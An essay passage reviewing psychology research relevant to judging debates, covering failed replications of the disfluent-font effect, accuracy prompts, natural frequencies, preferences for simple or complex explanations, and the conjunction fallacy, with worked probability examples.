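Telling people that they are wrong often fails to lead them to the right answer, so someone running a debate might want other ways to make the judge think harder. The best-known proposal is to print the problem in a hard-to-read typeface. Psychologists call difficulty in processing information disfluency, and for years academic and popular writers repeated the claim that a little of it improves reasoning. Much larger experiments have since found no such benefit. Evidence is better for methods that change what people pay attention to or how the problem is put to them.

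### The original experiment

Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre claimed in 2007 that difficult typefaces make people think harder. They gave the Cognitive Reflection Test to 40 Princeton student volunteers. Half read the three problems in black 12-point type, and the other half read them in smaller, pale grey italics. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) report in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* that the students averaged 1.90 correct answers with the clear type and 2.45 with the grey italics. Collins (2025) reports in *The study that just won't die* that 10% of the students with the clear type solved all three problems, compared with 65% of those with the grey italics.

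Alter and colleagues proposed that readers mistake hard-to-read print for a hard problem, and so lose confidence in the first answer that comes to mind. They then check it, and some discover that it is wrong. The team reported similar benefits in other experiments, including one in which participants furrowed their brows to create a feeling of effort.

The result was surprising, easy to describe and apparently useful, and it spread quickly. By 2015, it had appeared in more than 133 academic articles and three bestsellers, including Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and Malcolm Gladwell's *David and Goliath*. In November 2025, Collins found the claim in a new *Harvard Business Review* article about introducing AI tools. The article suggested that an AI transcription tool might show its text in a harder-to-read font so that people would check it more closely and correct more errors.

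### Seventeen studies instead of one

Meyer and colleagues pooled the original experiment with three published replications and 13 new ones of their own. The table compares the original results with the pooled ones.

| | Original, clear type | Original, hard-to-read type | All 17 studies, clear type | All 17 studies, hard-to-read type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 20 | 3,657 | 3,710 |
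| Solved the bat-and-ball problem | 80% | 75% | 42% | 41% |
| Solved the widget problem | 20% | 80% | 45% | 46% |
| Solved the lily pad problem | 90% | 90% | 55% | 55% |
| Average score out of 3 | 1.90 | 2.45 | 1.43 | 1.42 |

The 95% confidence interval for the effect of hard-to-read type runs from 0.06 fewer correct answers to 0.05 more. One online study supplied about 70% of the participants, so the pooled averages mostly reflect that study. But Meyer and colleagues also found no effect when they counted each study as one observation, and only the original experiment found a reliable benefit.

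The original improvement came entirely from the widget problem, which four of 20 students solved in clear type and 16 of 20 in grey italics. The clear-type group did unusually badly, since half of a separate sample of 300 Princeton students solved the same problem. If the clear-type group had matched that rate, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one Alter and colleagues observed about 36% of the time, instead of 3%.

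In response to an earlier failed replication, Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley argued that disfluency can help only people who are able to solve the problems once they think about them. The objection is reasonable, since many people can't solve the bat-and-ball problem even after a hint. Meyer and colleagues therefore looked for a benefit among more able participants. In four studies of Yale undergraduates, average scores were 2.16 with clear type and 2.09 with hard-to-read type. The effect of the typeface also didn't depend on participants' intelligence test scores.

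In two of the studies, participants could also revise their answers after learning that the tempting ones were wrong. Of 5,325 participants, 2,145 then had all three problems right, so they were able to solve them. Before the hint, these people had averaged 2.46 correct answers with clear type and 2.45 with hard-to-read type. Those scores left limited room for improvement, but with so many participants even a modest benefit from hard-to-read type should have been visible.

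Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2021), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, asked whether weak numeracy could be hiding a benefit of hard-to-read type. Their 310 participants answered the usual problems and a verbal version of the test, whose problems have tempting wrong answers but require no mathematics. Hard-to-read type did not help on the verbal problems, or on the usual ones at any level of numeracy. An updated meta-analysis of 18 studies estimated the effect at *g* = −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.03).

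### Where the proposed mechanism fails

Accuracy alone can't show which step of the mechanism is wrong, because people might lose confidence and think harder but still fail to find the answer. In *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency*, Thompson, Ackerman and colleagues (2013) defend experiments that also measured the earlier steps.

Hard-to-read type did not lower participants' feeling of rightness about their first answers or their confidence in their final ones. Alter and colleagues had reported lower confidence, but they measured it in separate groups, who either did a task involving no reasoning or looked at the problems without solving them. People may expect to do worse on a hard-to-read test but still feel just as sure of "10 cents" once they think of it.

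Participants took longer over hard-to-read problems in three of the four experiments that measured time. Thompson and colleagues argue that this was extra thinking and not just slower reading, because the typeface did not affect how fast people gave a quick first answer and delayed them only when they reconsidered. But they did not change their answers more often. Across four studies, Meyer and colleagues found that hard-to-read type lengthened the whole test by about three seconds, from 50 to 53. They doubt that the delay reflects deeper reasoning, partly because Guevara Pinto found that the typeface did not affect the size of people's pupils, which tend to widen during mental effort.

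Both teams suggest that people may have spent the extra time justifying their first answer. This would explain why they were slower but no less confident and no more accurate, though not the result for pupils. If so, a judge who reads the medical test debate in pale italics might spend a few more seconds finding reasons to believe the 90% answer.

Thompson and colleagues also explain why the typeface has so little effect. Grey italics make the bat-and-ball problem harder to read, but "10 cents" occurs to people just as quickly once they have read it. In their experiments, answers that came quickly felt more right, whichever typeface people saw. Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley maintain that making a problem easier to read helps make an answer easier to produce, but the timing of first answers is evidence against this.

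The two replication teams disagree about whether hard-to-read type helps people with high cognitive ability. Thompson and colleagues found in two experiments that it improved this group's scores. Meyer and colleagues pooled those experiments with others and found no such pattern across several measures of ability. Their larger sample makes it more likely that the earlier result was due to chance.

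### The same claim about syllogisms

Alter and colleagues also reported that hard-to-read type helps people judge syllogisms whose conclusions conflict with their beliefs. In their experiment with 41 participants, they gave results for only two syllogisms and excluded four others as too easy or too hard. Meyer and colleagues point out that those four did not show the predicted effect.

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated this experiment as part of a project that tested 28 psychological findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples around the world. Each finding was tested in about half of the samples. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives the original effect as *d* = 0.64 and the new estimate as −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.01. The project ran the test online, whereas the original was on paper. This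 is unlikely to explain the failure to replicate, because Meyer and colleagues found no difference between paper and screen in their studies of the reflection test.

Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, point out that the share of correct answers in such experiments does not separate discernment from response bias. Meyer and colleagues list four failed attempts to reproduce the benefit for syllogisms, including this study, and one successful attempt.

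Meyer and Frederick did reproduce one reported benefit of difficult typefaces, an effect on people's football bets, but it was tiny and disappeared when they phrased the question differently.

These failures show that making text unpleasant to read isn't enough to make people reason carefully. But hard-to-read type left people's confidence in their answers unchanged, so it was a poor test of whether careful reasoning is useful or whether confidence influences people's decision to check an answer.

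Other indirect prompts have worked no better than difficult typefaces. In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research*, Isler and Yilmaz (2022) excluded disfluency, a scrambled-sentence task, and pictures such as Rodin's *The Thinker* from their comparison because all had clearly failed replication attempts. They also cite two large studies in which people who wrote about a time when careful reasoning had served them well then reasoned no better than others. Those studies are less conclusive because they used shortened or translated versions of the writing task.

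### Asking for reflection directly

Asking people to think carefully can help more than a difficult typeface. In a second experiment with 311 people, Sirota and colleagues told participants to pay attention to the verbal problems and reflect on them, which substantially raised the share they solved. Performance on these problems could therefore improve, even though the typeface had shown no effect on it.

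Warnings have had less consistent effects on the bat-and-ball problem, perhaps because it requires a correct calculation as well as reflection. Someone who rereads a verbal problem carefully may already know enough to see the trick. The medical test problem also requires a calculation, so telling a judge to reflect would probably not be enough.

Asking people to justify their answers gives them a more definite task. Isler and colleagues had participants write at least one sentence explaining each answer on a second version of the reflection test, and scores rose. Isler and Yilmaz also cite older experiments in which having to justify a decision reduced overconfidence and made people less sensitive to how a choice was worded.

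Writing explanations takes much more time. In Isler and Yilmaz's own experiment, the typical participant took 389 seconds to complete a reasoning test with written explanations and 93 seconds without them. A debate judge will often have to write an explanation anyway, but the order might matter, because a judge who writes it after reaching a verdict may only defend their first answer.

### Judging a claim when it first appears

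Paying attention to accuracy early enough can also prevent repetition from making claims seem truer. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, tested this with claims about invented brands. Participants saw 60 claims, some labelled as advertising, some labelled as coming from scientific studies, and some with no source. After a short set of sums, they rated the truth of those 60 claims and 60 new ones on a six-point scale.

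In the first experiment, 527 people only read the claims in the first phase, and they later rated repeated claims as truer than new ones. In the second, 519 people rated the truth of each claim when they first saw it, and their later ratings of repeated and new claims did not differ reliably. Whether a claim was repeated accounted for 23% of the relevant variation in ratings in the first experiment and less than 1% in the second.

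Bell and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two experiments, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than a comparison within a single experiment. But the result agrees with earlier studies and with the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, who also found a much smaller effect of repetition when people judged truth at first exposure.

When people only read the claims, labelling some as advertising did not reliably lower their later ratings of those claims, and it made no difference whether 20% or 60% of the claims were advertising. When people judged each claim, they later rated the advertising claims slightly lower than the other repeated ones. Bell and colleagues think that people sometimes remember their earlier judgment when they see a claim again, and would then rely less on how familiar it feels.

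People easily forget such verdicts. Bell and colleagues cite an experiment by Nadarevic and Erdfelder in which the effect of repetition came back after a week, even though people had judged whether the statements were true when they first saw them. A method that relies on people remembering their earlier verdicts would therefore work better in a debate that ends in one sitting than in one that lasts for days.

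The timing also limits what a debate organizer can do about popular misconceptions. A patient who has heard for years that the medical test is "90% accurate" probably never rated that claim, and an instruction at the start of the debate comes too late to change this. The organizer could ask the judge to rate each new claim when a debater first makes it. This might prevent debaters from making an assertion more believable by repeating it, but it would not show the judge which assertions are true. Bell and colleagues' brands were fictional, so their experiments could not measure how well people tell true claims from false ones.

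### Explaining why the tempting answer is wrong

Training can give people knowledge that an instruction to reflect does not. Isler and Yilmaz describe a short online course that Isler and colleagues developed earlier. Participants answer three questions that each illustrate a common error. One error is neglecting the base rate, which also leads people to answer 90% in the medical test problem. Participants then see the correct answers with explanations, summarize in writing what they learned, and read an instruction to rely on reflection in the next task. The course improved scores on a second version of the reflection test.

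It combined several ingredients, so the result doesn't show how much the explanations helped. The writing or the final instruction may have contributed too. Another experiment tested something closer to method on its own. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics* (2025) reports that people did better on the bat-and-ball problem after Hoover and Healy had them solve an algebraic equation with the same structure.

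The same paper calls the evidence on training contradictory, but cites studies in which the benefits carried over to real situations or lasted several months. That would be a considerable advantage over a warning, which someone has to repeat before every task.

The designers of such training must know the error in advance. A course on base rates could prepare judges for the medical test and many other disputes about rare events. It would be less useful for a technical question if nobody has yet identified the tempting wrong answer. But in a debate, the honest debater can explain the error when it arises. The training studies give some reason to think that an explanation will help more than an objection alone, but in those studies no opponent argued that the explanation was wrong.

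### Restating the problem as counts

Natural frequencies make the problem easier instead of asking the reader to try harder. They are counts obtained by following one group of people and sorting them, first by whether they are ill and then by their test result. For the medical test, an honest debater could put the whole case like this: of 1,000 people, about 98 test positive, and only 9 of those 98 are ill. If *a* is the number of ill people who test positive and *b* is the number of healthy people who do, then

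$$P(\text{disease}\mid\text{positive})=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

This is Bayes' rule with the multiplication done in advance. Because *a* and *b* already reflect how rare the disease is, the reader can't leave that out by accident. Counts also direct attention to the people who test positive, the group the question is about.

The method also makes it easy to see what happens when the disease is rarer. Suppose it affects only one person in 1,000 and the test stays the same. Of 10,000 people, 10 are ill and 9 of them test positive, while about 899 of the 9,990 healthy people also test positive. Someone who tests positive now has about a 1% chance of being ill (9 out of about 908). A judge can see why by comparing 9 with 899, without knowing any formula.

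Physicians tested by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer and medical students tested by Feufel and colleagues did much better with counts than with probabilities. But in each study, about a third of those given counts still answered wrongly, so an honest debater can't assume that restating probabilities as counts will be enough to convince the judge.

Although these results and those for typefaces come from different tasks and can't be ranked on a single scale, the contrast makes sense. Hard-to-read type slows people down by a few seconds but leaves them with the same calculation. Counts reduce the amount of calculation, so they help even people who make no extra effort.

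A dishonest debater can use counts too. Suppose one says, truthfully, that 90 of every 100 ill people test positive, compared with only 9 of every 100 healthy people. A judge who adds these figures together will conclude that 90 of the 99 people who test positive are ill, or about 91%. This is wrong because it assumes that half of everyone tested has the disease. Natural frequencies avoid the error by starting from a single group in which the disease is as rare as it really is. The honest debater can expose the trick by asking how many of 1,000 people tested are ill, but the judge must still realize that the answer, 10, changes the result.

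## When people prefer a simple explanation and when a complex one

Counts can make a true answer simpler to work out, but people may not prefer simple answers. Many writers assume that they do, an assumption that resembles Ockham's razor, the advice not to suppose more than one needs to. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, however, that scientists use the razor in various related ways. Psychologists have tested the preference mainly with causal explanations, which state why something happened. People strongly prefer the simple explanation in some of these experiments and the complex one in others.

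### What counts as simple

The most obvious way to measure an explanation's simplicity is to count its causes. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017), call this node simplicity. They contrast it with root simplicity, which counts only the causes that the explanation leaves unexplained.

Suppose Billy is tired and losing weight. One explanation is that he has insomnia and, for unrelated reasons, has also lost his appetite. Another is that depression caused both the insomnia and the loss of appetite. The second explanation is less simple if we count every cause, because it has three and the first has two. But it has greater root simplicity, because it leaves only the depression unexplained, while the first leaves two causes unexplained.

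Pacer and Lombrozo tested which measure people follow, using invented diseases on an alien planet. Their first experiment had 36 participants who passed reading checks. When one extra disease could explain two others, 83% of participants chose the account that included it. When the extra disease could explain only one other, both accounts left a single cause unexplained, and 44% chose the account with the extra disease. If people only wanted fewer causes, most would have left out the extra disease in both cases.

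In a second experiment, 291 people also saw how often the diseases occurred together in a sample of 120 aliens. They still favoured the shared cause more than these frequencies justified, as if they had given it a 69% chance before seeing the sample. About half of the people recruited failed the checks, so the result applies to attentive readers. A conference abstract co-written by Chu and Tenenbaum presents a model that explains this form of the preference using probability alone. People may therefore be avoiding an unlikely coincidence rather than seeking simplicity for its own sake.

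An explanation can also be simple because it is short, though a short text can name five causes and a long one can describe a single fault. Statisticians often count free parameters instead, which are the numbers a model can adjust to fit the data. A flexible model fits the noise in the data as well as the pattern, and then predicts new cases badly. The Akaike information criterion therefore charges a model for each parameter:

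$$\text{AIC}=2k-2\ln L$$

Here *k* is the number of parameters and *L* is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model. Lower scores are better, so an extra parameter is worth adding only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. Ordinary people seem to accept extra complexity for a smaller improvement in fit. *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2019) describes earlier research in which people chose more complicated curves through a set of points than statistical theory recommends. They also believed that the complicated curves lay closer to the points when the fit was the same.

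The experiments on causal simplicity apply to disputes in which one side blames one cause and the other blames several. A preference for fewer causes does not explain the appeal of the 90% answer to the medical test problem, because the two possible explanations for a positive result, the disease and a false alarm, each involve a single cause.

### When simplicity is a sign of truth

Preferring the explanation with fewer causes is often reasonable. Let *A* be a single cause, *B* and *C* two independent causes that must both be present, and *E* the evidence. In its odds form, Bayes' rule gives

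$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B,C\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)\,P(C)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B,C)}$$

The first fraction on the right compares how common the causes are, and the second compares how well they account for the evidence. If each cause has probability *p* and both explanations fit equally well, the odds in favour of the single cause are *p*/*p*², or 1/*p*. Simplicity is therefore a strong sign of truth when causes are rare and a weak one when they are common.

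Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a plane crash. Either the landing system failed, or the wings and the engine both failed, and each failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The landing system is therefore 1,000 times as likely to be responsible as the other two together. Black smoke from the engine before the crash could reverse this. If the crash and the smoke together had a 1 in 10,000 chance of following a landing-system failure, but were certain to follow the double failure, the odds in favor of the simple explanation would be 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 to 10, making the complex explanation ten times as likely.

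A complex explanation can also be more likely than a simple one when both fit the evidence equally well. Suppose a patient has two symptoms. One disease, which affects 1 person in 1,000, always causes both. Two other diseases each affect 1 person in 20, and one always causes the first symptom while the other always causes the second. If these two diseases occur independently, the chance of having both is 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 400, so the complex explanation is 2.5 times as likely as the simple one.

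A preference for simple explanations need not be a bias, because simple explanations are often more probable. In an experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall (1993), people were asked to explain why a woman was tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. They preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to one in which she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had a virus. They may have thought that pregnancy was more likely than the other three causes together, and the probabilities they gave for the separate causes implied that it was.

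### Choosing between one disease and two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, separated simplicity from probability by telling people how common the possible causes were. Her participants, mostly students, diagnosed an alien named Treda, who has purple spots and sore minttels, an invented body part. One disease always causes both symptoms, two other diseases each always cause one of them, and nothing else causes either. Participants chose the explanation they found most satisfying.

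When participants knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease. Of them, 39% said that one disease was more likely than two, another 39% said that one was enough to account for both symptoms, and 17% mentioned simplicity.

In the next experiment, 144 participants also learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. The single disease always affected 50. Lombrozo varied the numbers for the other two, and participants had to work out how many aliens had both. For instance, if 268 aliens have one disease and 280 have the other, about 100 should have both (268 × 280 ÷ 750), twice as many as have the single disease. Another 108 participants saw pictures of aliens testing positive or negative for each disease instead of reading the totals. The table shows what percentage of participants in each version chose the single disease, for the ratios where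 Lombrozo reported it.

| Probability of one disease compared with two | Share choosing one if choices matched the probabilities | Actual share, written totals | Actual share, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 9 to 10 | 47% | 89% | 59% |
| 2 to 3 | 40% | 61% | Not tested |
| 1 to 2 | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 39% | 41% |

Participants responded to the frequencies, but they needed disproportionate evidence to accept two diseases. With written totals, they chose as if they initially believed that one disease was about four times as likely as two (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). In the human case above, the pair of diseases is 2.5 times as likely as the single disease, but a group with this bias would wrongly favour the single disease by 4 to 2.5, or about 62% to 38%.

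The factor of four is only a rough guide to the strength of the preference. Each row of written totals represents 18 people, and the calculation treats the share of a group that chooses an answer as one person's degree of belief. With pictures, the implied preference was only about two to one.

Choosing the simple explanation also seemed to distort people's memory of the evidence. In the picture version, the single disease affected about 7% of aliens. When the two-disease explanation was twice as likely as the single-disease one, participants who chose the single disease estimated its frequency at 19%, while those who chose two diseases estimated it at 8%. The two groups' estimates for the other two diseases did not differ reliably. Lombrozo thinks the choice caused the overestimate, because the overestimate appeared only when the single disease was an unlikely explanation. A judge who settles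 early on a simple answer might misremember how well the facts supported it.

At the ratio of 2 to 3, the share of participants who chose the single disease fell from 61% to 17% when Lombrozo told them that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases, compared with the 50 who had the single disease. When the question asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, without giving the figure of 73, 46% chose the single disease, which was not reliably lower than 61%. The missing figure therefore seems to have mattered more than the wording of the question.

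Most participants could have worked out the missing figure. On a separate question, 69% of those given written totals correctly calculated the probability of two things occurring together. But those who did were not reliably more likely than the others to choose two diseases. An honest debater defending a complex explanation should therefore state how often the causes occur together, rather than leave the judge to calculate it.

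Research by Vrantsidis, described in Neuroscience News, suggests that people attend to the causes an explanation includes and overlook those it rules out. This can matter a great deal when a simple explanation implies that common causes are absent. At the ratio of 1 to 10 in Lombrozo's experiment, the two diseases in the complex explanation affected 610 and 620 of the 750 aliens. If all three diseases occur independently, fewer than two aliens should have only the disease in the simple explanation, while about 471 should have only the other two. Lombrozo's ratios don't account for this, because her participants read "Treda has this disease" as leaving open whether she had others too, which is much more likely to be true than "this disease and nothing else."

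### Everyday explanations

Complex explanations do better when people judge accounts of real events. In *Not so simple! Causal mechanisms increase preference for complex explanations* (2023), Zemla, Sloman and colleagues followed up their surprising 2017 result. For the earlier research, they took 24 answers to eight questions about history, law, public health and social policy from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for plain explanations. Each of 235 people read one answer and rated its quality and other features.

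Answers that people found more complex also received higher quality ratings (*r* = 0.49). The number of unexplained causes, which the researchers counted themselves, predicted quality ratings even better (*r* = 0.64). Pacer and Lombrozo used the same measure, but here people preferred more unexplained causes instead of fewer. The link was weaker and no longer reliable once the researchers accounted for each answer's length and how well written it seemed. A good writer may also know more causes, so the reason for the preference is hard to isolate with only 24 answers.

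In their second, more controlled experiment, they prepared two explanations for each of six questions, such as why China's population kept growing despite its one-child policy. For that question, one explanation cited exemptions for ethnic minorities and rural families, and the other cited longer lives and wealthy couples who could afford the fines. A third version joined the two. Of 90 participants, 75 gave higher average ratings to the joined explanations than to the separate ones. For all six questions, the joined version scored above the average of its two parts, and for three it scored reliably higher than the better part. No joined version scored lower than either part, even though most gave more causes than readers had said a good answer needed.

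Joining the explanations also made them longer and more detailed, so the number of causes may not be the only reason for the higher ratings. The causes were also compatible, because exemptions and longer lives could both have increased the population. Participants rated how good the explanation was, not how likely it was to be true. One of the causes, a falling death rate, was false; the rate had risen slightly. People might therefore like an explanation more after someone adds a false cause to it, although adding a claim can never make the whole explanation more probable.

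In five 2023 experiments, Zemla and colleagues found that people prefer simplicity less when explanations include mechanisms, which describe how a cause produces its effect. For example, the explanation "longer lives increased the population" gains a mechanism if it adds that people who live longer overlap with more generations of their descendants. An explanation with several causes has more links to describe, so including mechanisms can make it seem more complete. Without mechanisms, readers are more likely to compare explanations by how likely they are to be correct.

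*Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) proposes that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains. In four studies, people preferred simple explanations for simple events and complex ones for complex events. This held whether they were predicting what a satisfying explanation would look like, writing one themselves or evaluating explanations written by others. For example, a reader might accept that a cup broke because someone dropped it, but find "one man's greed" too simple an explanation for a war.

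Complexity matching could mislead a judge, because complicated events sometimes have one simple cause. A power grid might fail because an engineer entered one wrong number. A dishonest debater could emphasize how complicated the blackout was and argue that no single mistake could have caused it.

### Science that explains nothing

Irrelevant detail can also make an explanation more satisfying to readers. In 2008, Weisberg, Keil, Goodstein, Rawson and Gray gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by a good or a bad explanation. Some versions added a logically irrelevant statement about the brain, such as which brain area was involved. People without expertise, including students taking a neuroscience course, found explanations with the added neuroscience more satisfying, especially when the explanation was bad. Neuroscience experts did not share this preference.

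Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor reported in 2016 that the effect extends beyond explanations that mention the brain. Across several sciences, people preferred explanations that referred to smaller parts or more basic processes, even when the reference added nothing to the argument. A biologist can mention chemistry without using it to explain anything, just as a psychologist can mention neurons.

These researchers' results show that non-experts can prefer a longer, more technical explanation to a plain one. Like Zemla and colleagues, they asked about the quality of explanations, so their results do not show that people became more likely to believe a false conclusion. In an AI debate about science, either debater could easily add such technical detail. The opponent would have to explain why it is irrelevant, and a judge without expertise might be unable to tell whether the detail is relevant.

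### Simplicity as a sign of one thing and complexity of another

To reconcile these findings, Johnson and colleagues propose that people treat simplicity as a sign that a cause is common, and so likely before the evidence is considered, and complexity as a sign that an explanation fits the evidence. These signs are rough substitutes for the two fractions in Bayes' rule, and which sign prevails should depend on how uncertain each fraction is.

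To test this, they adapted Lombrozo's diseases to elves and other imaginary creatures. One disease could cause two symptoms, and two others could each cause one of them. They asked some participants whether an elf picked at random was more likely to have the single disease or the pair. On a scale from −5 for the simple option to 5 for the complex one, the average was −2.19. They asked others whether an elf with the single disease or one with the pair was more likely to develop both symptoms, and the average was 1.41. The descriptions gave no figures for either judgment, so people seem to have relied on the number of diseases for both.

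If diseases always cause their symptoms, the simple and complex explanations both fit perfectly, so the complex one has no advantage. Johnson and colleagues therefore predicted that people would prefer simplicity less strongly when diseases cause symptoms only some of the time. In one version of Treda's case, the single disease caused both symptoms 80% of the time, and the other two diseases each caused one symptom 90% of the time. The two explanations then fit almost equally well, since the two diseases together would cause both symptoms 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). As predicted, the average preference for the single disease fell from 3.81 points to 3.00, and it fell to about 2.5 when the diseases were even less reliable. The drop was modest, and people clearly preferred the single disease in every version.

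People's preference also depends on the subject of the explanation. In two further studies, Johnson and colleagues wrote similar problems about physical systems (such as ultraviolet waves), living things, manufactured objects and social life (such as teamwork in volleyball). In one study, people judged separately which causes were more likely to occur and which would better account for the evidence. In the other, they judged which explanation was most likely. Negative numbers in the table mean that people favoured the simple explanation, and positive numbers mean that they favoured the complex one.

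| Subject | Which causes are more likely to occur | Which would better account for the evidence | Which explanation is most likely, if causes always work | Which explanation is most likely, if causes sometimes work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical systems | −1.11 | 0.10 | −2.76 | −2.15 |
| Living things | −0.90 | 0.29 | −2.59 | −2.15 |
| Manufactured objects | −0.75 | 0.75 | −2.32 | −1.81 |
| Social life | 0.08 | 1.00 | −1.81 | −1.22 |

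People apparently expect physical events to have few causes and social events to have many. But even for social events, where the two judgments together should have favoured the complex explanation, people still preferred the simple one. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the percentages included in the last study made people rely less on complexity as a sign of good fit. Their theory is better at explaining when the preference for simplicity weakens than at predicting when people will prefer a complex explanation.

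### Which questions favour which side

The opposing results come from tasks that differ in several ways. Realistic topics alone cannot explain the preference for complex explanations, because people preferred simple explanations even when the topic was volleyball teams. Asking about satisfaction instead of probability cannot explain it either, because Lombrozo asked for the most satisfying explanation and found a strong preference for the one that involved a single disease.

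Whether the explanations compete seems to matter more. According to *Inside Ockham's Razor*, studies of simplicity have often made participants choose between one cause that produces several effects and several causes that produce one effect each. In the Chinese population example, the complex explanation included both of the simpler ones, so readers gave up nothing by preferring it. The conference abstract *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports a study of 544 adults that varied the arrangement of causes. The preference for simplicity was strongest when one or two causes explained two independent effects, modest when one or two causes explained a single effect, and reversed in a third arrangement.

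Sehl, Denison and Friedman (2024) tested 2,820 people and found that they preferred simple explanations when they had no statistics about how common or reliable the causes were. When they had these statistics, the preference often shrank or reversed. People showed the same pattern when choosing a method for producing an outcome. Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* summarizes the experiments. In the University of Waterloo's *Simplicity is key to understanding and achieving goals*, Sehl says that using fewer causes seems both faster and more effective, which suggests that people like simple explanations partly because they seem efficient.

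A debate judge must choose between rival answers, like Lombrozo's participants, but reads full arguments about real subjects, like the readers of the Reddit answers. We therefore cannot assume that judges generally prefer simple explanations. A debater who blames a machine's two faults on one broken part probably has an advantage over an opponent who blames two parts, at least until the opponent shows that those parts often fail together. In a debate about why a government fell or why prices rose, the debater who lists several causes and describes how each one worked may be more convincing.

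The honest debater may have either the simpler or the more complex explanation. If a bank collapsed because one trader hid his losses, a dishonest debater could blame weak regulation, rising interest rates and a nervous public, and explain in detail how each contributed. The honest debater would then be defending the simpler explanation to people who expect this kind of event to have many causes.

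## The conjunction fallacy and the persuasiveness of coherent detail

A debater who explains how each of several causes contributed can be more convincing than one who gives only the answer, even though each added detail could also be wrong. Psychologists have studied the simplest form of this problem, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" more probable than A alone.

### The conjunction rule

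Two claims can't be more likely to be true together than either is on its own. The proof takes one line, because A is true either with B or without it and no probability is negative:

$$P(A)=P(A\text{ and }B)+P(A\text{ and not }B)\ \ge\ P(A\text{ and }B)$$

The rule holds for any two claims, related or not, and longer accounts lose more probability. Suppose an honest debater applies the 9% answer to a real patient. The answer then relies on five claims: the disease affects 1% of people, the test detects 90% of cases, it gives a false alarm in 9% of healthy people, the patient had no symptoms that made illness more likely beforehand, and the laboratory tested the right sample. If each claim is 95% likely and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is

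$$0.95^5\approx 0.774$$

or about 77%. Ten such claims would all be true about 60% of the time, and fourteen less than half the time.

The claims in an argument are rarely independent, but dependence makes only a limited difference here. Each of the five claims has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is between 5% and 25%. The probability that all five are true is therefore between 75% and 95%, and it reaches 95% only if the claims are always true or false together.

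### Linda and the forecasters

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller.

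Making the rule more obvious had limited success. When the shorter statement said that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, 57% of 75 students still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When 60 students could win an imaginary 10 dollars by betting correctly, 56% bet on the feminist bank teller. Training in statistics made more difference. On a rating scale, 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses committed the fallacy, compared with 82% of undergraduates.

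Even experts committed the conjunction fallacy in their own field. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to consider patients, such as a woman with a blood clot in her lungs, and rank each patient's possible symptoms by likelihood. On average, 91% ranked a typical symptom together with a rare one as more likely than the rare one alone.

The 115 forecasters, most of them professional analysts, took part in a congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, although the first event includes every case of the second. (Both averages are geometric means, which suit estimates that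 differ by large factors.) The two groups' estimates were inconsistent, but no forecaster saw both versions, so the result doesn't show that any one person contradicted themselves.

Tversky and Kahneman warn that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't show how often people make such errors in everyday life. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) adds that the fallacy does not occur for all or even most pairs of claims.

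### How a detail can raise fit and lower probability

A detail can make an account fit the evidence better while making it less probable. Suppose a group of women includes 20 bank tellers, 5 of whom are active feminists. The description of Linda fits 2 of the 5 feminists and 1 of the other 15, so it fits 40% of the feminist bank tellers but only 15% of all the bank tellers. Yet among the women it fits, 3 are bank tellers and only 2 are feminist bank tellers. People who rank the two groups by how well the description fits them will therefore get the opposite order from people who rank them by how likely Linda is to belong to each.

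In the forecasting problem, the added detail supplies a cause. It is hard to imagine why the superpowers would break off relations until someone mentions an invasion. A motive can likewise make a crime easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman told 171 students about Mr P., a secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling, and asked them to rank several possible findings of a police investigation by probability. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict, compared with 50% when the finding added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. He could have killed the employee for other reasons, so the version with the motive must be less probable.

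Tversky and Kahneman write that an attorney who guesses at unknown facts, such as a motive, may strengthen a case by making it more coherent, although these additions "can only lower probability".

### Four explanations

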